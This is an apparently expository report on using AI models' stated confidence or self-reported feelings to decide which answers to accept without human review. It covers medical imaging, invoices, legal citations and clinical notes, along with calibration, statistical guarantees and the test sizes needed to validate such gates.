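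The scans also differed in ways unrelated to disease. For example, the skull had been digitally removed from the patients' images but not from the volunteers'. To isolate the effect of how common lesions are, the researchers reweighted the patients' slices while keeping each model's error rates on slices with and without lesions fixed. Gemma's "yes" answers were wrong 17% of the time when 70% of slices had lesions, and 81% of the time when 10% did.

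Testing a gate only on healthy people could therefore be badly misleading. InternVL2.5-8B called about 4% of the healthy volunteers' slices abnormal, so it met the 5% limit without deferring anything, but it missed 58% of the patients' lesions.

A small group of very confident answers can be unusually accurate without changing the averages much. Gemma must have such a group, because its "yes" answers are wrong 17% of the time overall, yet the gate found a quarter of the slices with at most 10% errors.

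### Why recalibration can't repair the order

MedGemma's "yes" answers were right about 84% of the time and its "no" answers 38% of the time. But it seems to have stated "no" slightly more confidently, so a gate that accepts the most confident answers first tends to start with the less reliable ones. Recalibration might lower its stated confidence from 95% to a more accurate 60%. However, if answers with higher original confidence still get higher adjusted confidence, their order stays the same, and a threshold adjusted to match would accept the same answers as before.

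An operator could move the "yes" answers to the top by recalibrating "yes" and "no" separately. But this works only if the operator already knows how often each answer is right in the relevant population, and it doesn't change the order among the "yes" answers.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) reports the same problem in text. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters answered more than 10,000 questions, nearly all about a passage it had just read, and got 81% right. Its stated confidence was better calibrated than a probe trained on answers marked right or wrong, with a calibration error of 0.07 against 0.22. But when at most 10% of accepted answers could be wrong, using the probe's scores would allow 85.5% of answers to be accepted, and using stated confidence would allow none. The model used only eight confidence levels, and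 even the highest contained too many errors. The probe's poor calibration was easier to fix, since rescaling its scores cut the error to 0.006 without changing how they ranked the answers.

### When "uneasy" goes with a tumour

A model that sees a tumour on a scan may say it is uneasy because a tumour is bad news, even if its answer is reliable. This is plausible because the emotion vectors in Claude follow whichever emotion suits the text, but nobody has tested whether self-reports follow the content of a scan in the same way.

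Suppose that a model says "uneasy" whenever it reports a tumour and "calm" whenever it does not, and that a gate accepts only the calm answers. If the model detects lesions as well as Gemma-4-12B did in the patients, the gate's performance depends almost entirely on how common lesions are:

| Share of slices with a lesion | Answers accepted as "calm" | Wrong among those | AUROC of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
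| 0% | 70% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 67% | 6% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 54% | 35% | 0.48 |
| 70% | 48% | 56% | 0.29 |

Using the model's stated label to decide which answers to accept looks perfect on healthy volunteers. In the glioma clinic, more than half of the accepted answers are wrong, and the model's more reliable answers go to the radiologist instead. The model is the same in both settings, and its label never contained any information beyond the answer itself.

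A gate can also have a low error rate and still let through the errors that matter most. If only 1% of slices had a lesion, about 0.5% of the calm answers would be wrong, well within a 1% limit. But all of those errors would be missed lesions, and the gate would let through 38% of all lesions unreviewed. An operator would need a separate limit for missed lesions.

The label "uneasy" is useful here only if it varies among answers that report the same thing. Uneasy "yes" answers would have to be wrong more often than calm "yes" answers, and likewise for "no". The same test applies outside medicine if a model sounds uneasy about every contract that mentions a lawsuit or every overdue invoice.

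### Invoices, case law and clinical notes

Other recent tests of using stated confidence to decide which answers to act on have had similar results. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, 2026) found that models answering questions about medical images remained overconfident regardless of their size or how the prompt asked for confidence. The more successful methods add checks that don't depend on the model's self-reported confidence.

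In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two vision-language models extract details such as dates and totals from three public collections of invoices and order forms. With a 10% error budget, the models' stated confidence was enough to approve between 0.1% and 7.0% of the details without review.

The researchers then trained a program on 34 inputs, including whether the image was sharp, whether the value appeared where similar documents have it, whether the tax and the net amount added up to the total, and whether the other model read the same value. With all the checks, the gate approved 49% to 72% of the details at the same budget. The Qwen model got only 52% of the details on real invoices right, so even with a perfect score the gate could have approved no more than 57% of them. Using Qwen's own readings, the gate approved 39%, compared with 1.6% using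 stated confidence.

In law, the right answer may not be among the options. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used a test in which a model has to pick the statement that a US court cited an earlier case to support. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case, and he added the option "none of these". Six general-purpose language models picked a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of the items with no right statement. Demir then tested four cheaper decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them picked a wrong statement in 30% of the items with no right statement, but it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the items that had one. Accepting the most accurate language model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved its wrong citations but sent more items to a person.

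Extra checks helped less when deciding which classifications of clinical notes to accept. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to sort 5,000 notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. Their gate for accepting answers combined the classifier's own probability with a check that the symptoms in the note supported the category and a check for problems such as mixed scripts. It accepted 72.3% of the notes with 84.4% accuracy, while a gate using the probability alone accepted 75.0% with 80.2% accuracy. The extra checks reduced the number of accepted errors from about 740 to about 560, but nearly 16% of the accepted answers were still wrong.

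Combining signals helps most when they fail on different questions. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found many mistakes that a small Qwen model repeated consistently, so checking whether its answers agreed did not catch them. A probe trained on right and wrong answers often did. Across four models and three sets of questions, combining the probe with measures of the model's uncertainty was generally better for choosing which answers to act on than using those measures alone. The main exception was on the hardest medical questions, where adding the probe to agreement among repeated answers did not help.

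### What a statistical guarantee assumes

If an operator tries many thresholds and picks one that just meets the error budget, that threshold's success will be partly luck. Several methods account for this by using answers already marked right or wrong to calculate an upper bound on the error rate above each threshold. They accept a threshold only if the bound is within the budget. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses such a rule, which works with any uncertainty score.

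*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested how much five models could do on medical image questions under such a guarantee. The method, Learn-then-Test, tries 100 thresholds and bounds the error rate at each one strictly enough that the final choice still carries 95% confidence. On new questions, the error rate exceeded a 20% limit in 1 of 210 cases with thresholds chosen this way, and in 409 of 778 cases with thresholds picked from the observed error rate alone.

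In exchange, the gate accepts far fewer answers. When the models rated their own answers from 0 to 100, the method couldn't guarantee a 20% budget for any share of the answers pooled across the five models, on any of the three question sets. Retraining a probe on 500 questions about scans and X-rays and setting the threshold on another 500 gave the best result, with 37.6% of answers accepted. No score in the study could guarantee a 5% budget for any share of the answers.

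The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold, and this assumption is easy to break. When Kotte applied thresholds to a different dataset on which the model's error rate was above the budget, 14 of 16 gates exceeded the budget. In a hospital, a new scanner or a different mix of patients could have the same effect.

The marked answers must also be independent. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had five models answer each question, and models tend to fail on the same questions. Counting the five answers as separate evidence would have let one gate accept 26.9% of answers when the evidence supported only 6.0%, and the looser gate exceeded its allowed error rate on new questions. The guarantee also limits only the average error rate among accepted answers, so it doesn't protect any particular patient.

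### How many cases an operator has to check

An operator who has already fixed the threshold can work out the size of the test with a simple formula. If the true error rate among accepted answers is *b*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − b)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most *b*, this chance must be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − b)

For a 5% budget this gives 59 cases without an error, and for a 1% budget it gives 299. If the operator plans to tolerate some errors, the test has to be larger:

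| Errors allowed in the test | Accepted cases needed for a 5% budget | Accepted cases needed for a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The operator has to choose a row before starting, because adding cases after each error would give a bad gate many chances to pass.

A good gate can easily fail the smallest test, which allows no errors in 59 cases. A gate with a true error rate of 2% would pass it only 30% of the time. A test that allows four errors in 181 cases is just as strict about the 5% limit, and the same gate would pass it 70% of the time.

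These numbers include only the answers that the gate accepts. If it accepts a quarter of all cases, the operator needs about 236 cases to get 59 accepted ones. The cases must also be independent. Nine slices from one patient count as one case, so the 59 accepted cases must come from 59 different patients.

Choosing the threshold on the same cases again raises the number of error-free cases needed. If an operator tries 100 thresholds and divides the 5% risk equally among them, each threshold needs 149 accepted cases without an error. A label with only two values, such as "calm" and "uneasy", has a small advantage because it allows only one useful threshold.

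The operator has to repeat the test for each population the gate will serve. Pooling 50 healthy volunteers with 9 glioma patients would give 59 cases, but 9 patients are too few to show how reliable the gate is for patients. A limit on missed lesions needs a separate test. To show that accepted answers miss at most 5% of lesions, the operator needs 59 patients with lesions and no misses among the accepted answers. If only 1% of people have a lesion, finding those 59 means examining about 5,900 people. The operator also has to repeat all the tests after a model update, because post-training may suppress the reports of distress that an affective label depends on.

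### The best case for an affective label

A gate could use an affective label as one input among many. The label takes only a few tokens to generate and is available even from commercial models whose activations outsiders can't read. OCBC's gate already uses stated confidence this way. Stated confidence ranks only in the middle of the gate's 34 inputs, and the program learns how much weight to give it. The program could do the same with a reported feeling, and learn to ignore it if it proved uninformative.

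The likely gain is small, though. Suppose two scores are bell-shaped, with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and that they are independent once we know whether an answer is right. Let *d* be the distance between the average score for right answers and the average for wrong ones, in standard deviations. The scores then combine as

d² = d₁² + d₂², with AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Adding a label with an AUROC of 0.60 to a gate with an AUROC of 0.80 raises it to 0.81. Even a label at 0.65, a level that no affective rating reached in the larger models tested by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, would raise it only to 0.82. Any overlap between the signals would usually make the gain smaller still.

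A stated feeling probably overlaps with other scores drawn from the model's output, because it comes from the same model as the answer. Kotte combined several such scores for each model, but the rankings improved only slightly and he couldn't guarantee any additional gates. OCBC's larger gain came partly from outside evidence, such as the layout of earlier invoices. An affective label would be most valuable if it flagged the mistakes that a model repeats every time. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, because the feeling-of-knowing score that Fu and colleagues trained was highest on those mistakes.

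An operator might use the label only as a veto, so that every "uneasy" case goes to a person but "calm" is never enough on its own to accept an answer. This can't increase the number of errors that get through, but it can increase the error rate among accepted answers. In the glioma clinic example, accepting everything would let through 358 errors per 1,000 slices, an error rate of 36%. Vetoing uneasy answers would cut the number of errors to 269, but 56% of the remaining answers would be wrong, and reviewers would spend their time on the more reliable answers.

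A fair test would train the gate twice, once with the real labels and once with the same labels shuffled among the answers, and compare how many new answers each version accepts at the same error limit. The real labels would have to increase that number in each population by enough to justify the extra checking after every update. Kotte proves that adding an input preserves a statistical guarantee if the operator uses separate cases to train the combination of inputs and to set the threshold.

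No deployed system appears to use a model's reported feelings to decide which answers to act on. None of these studies of gates tested reported feelings, even as a minor input. They also all used existing datasets or records instead of live decisions. The closest proposal, the desperation alarm that Sofroniew and colleagues suggest, would monitor the model's activations instead of asking the model how it feels.
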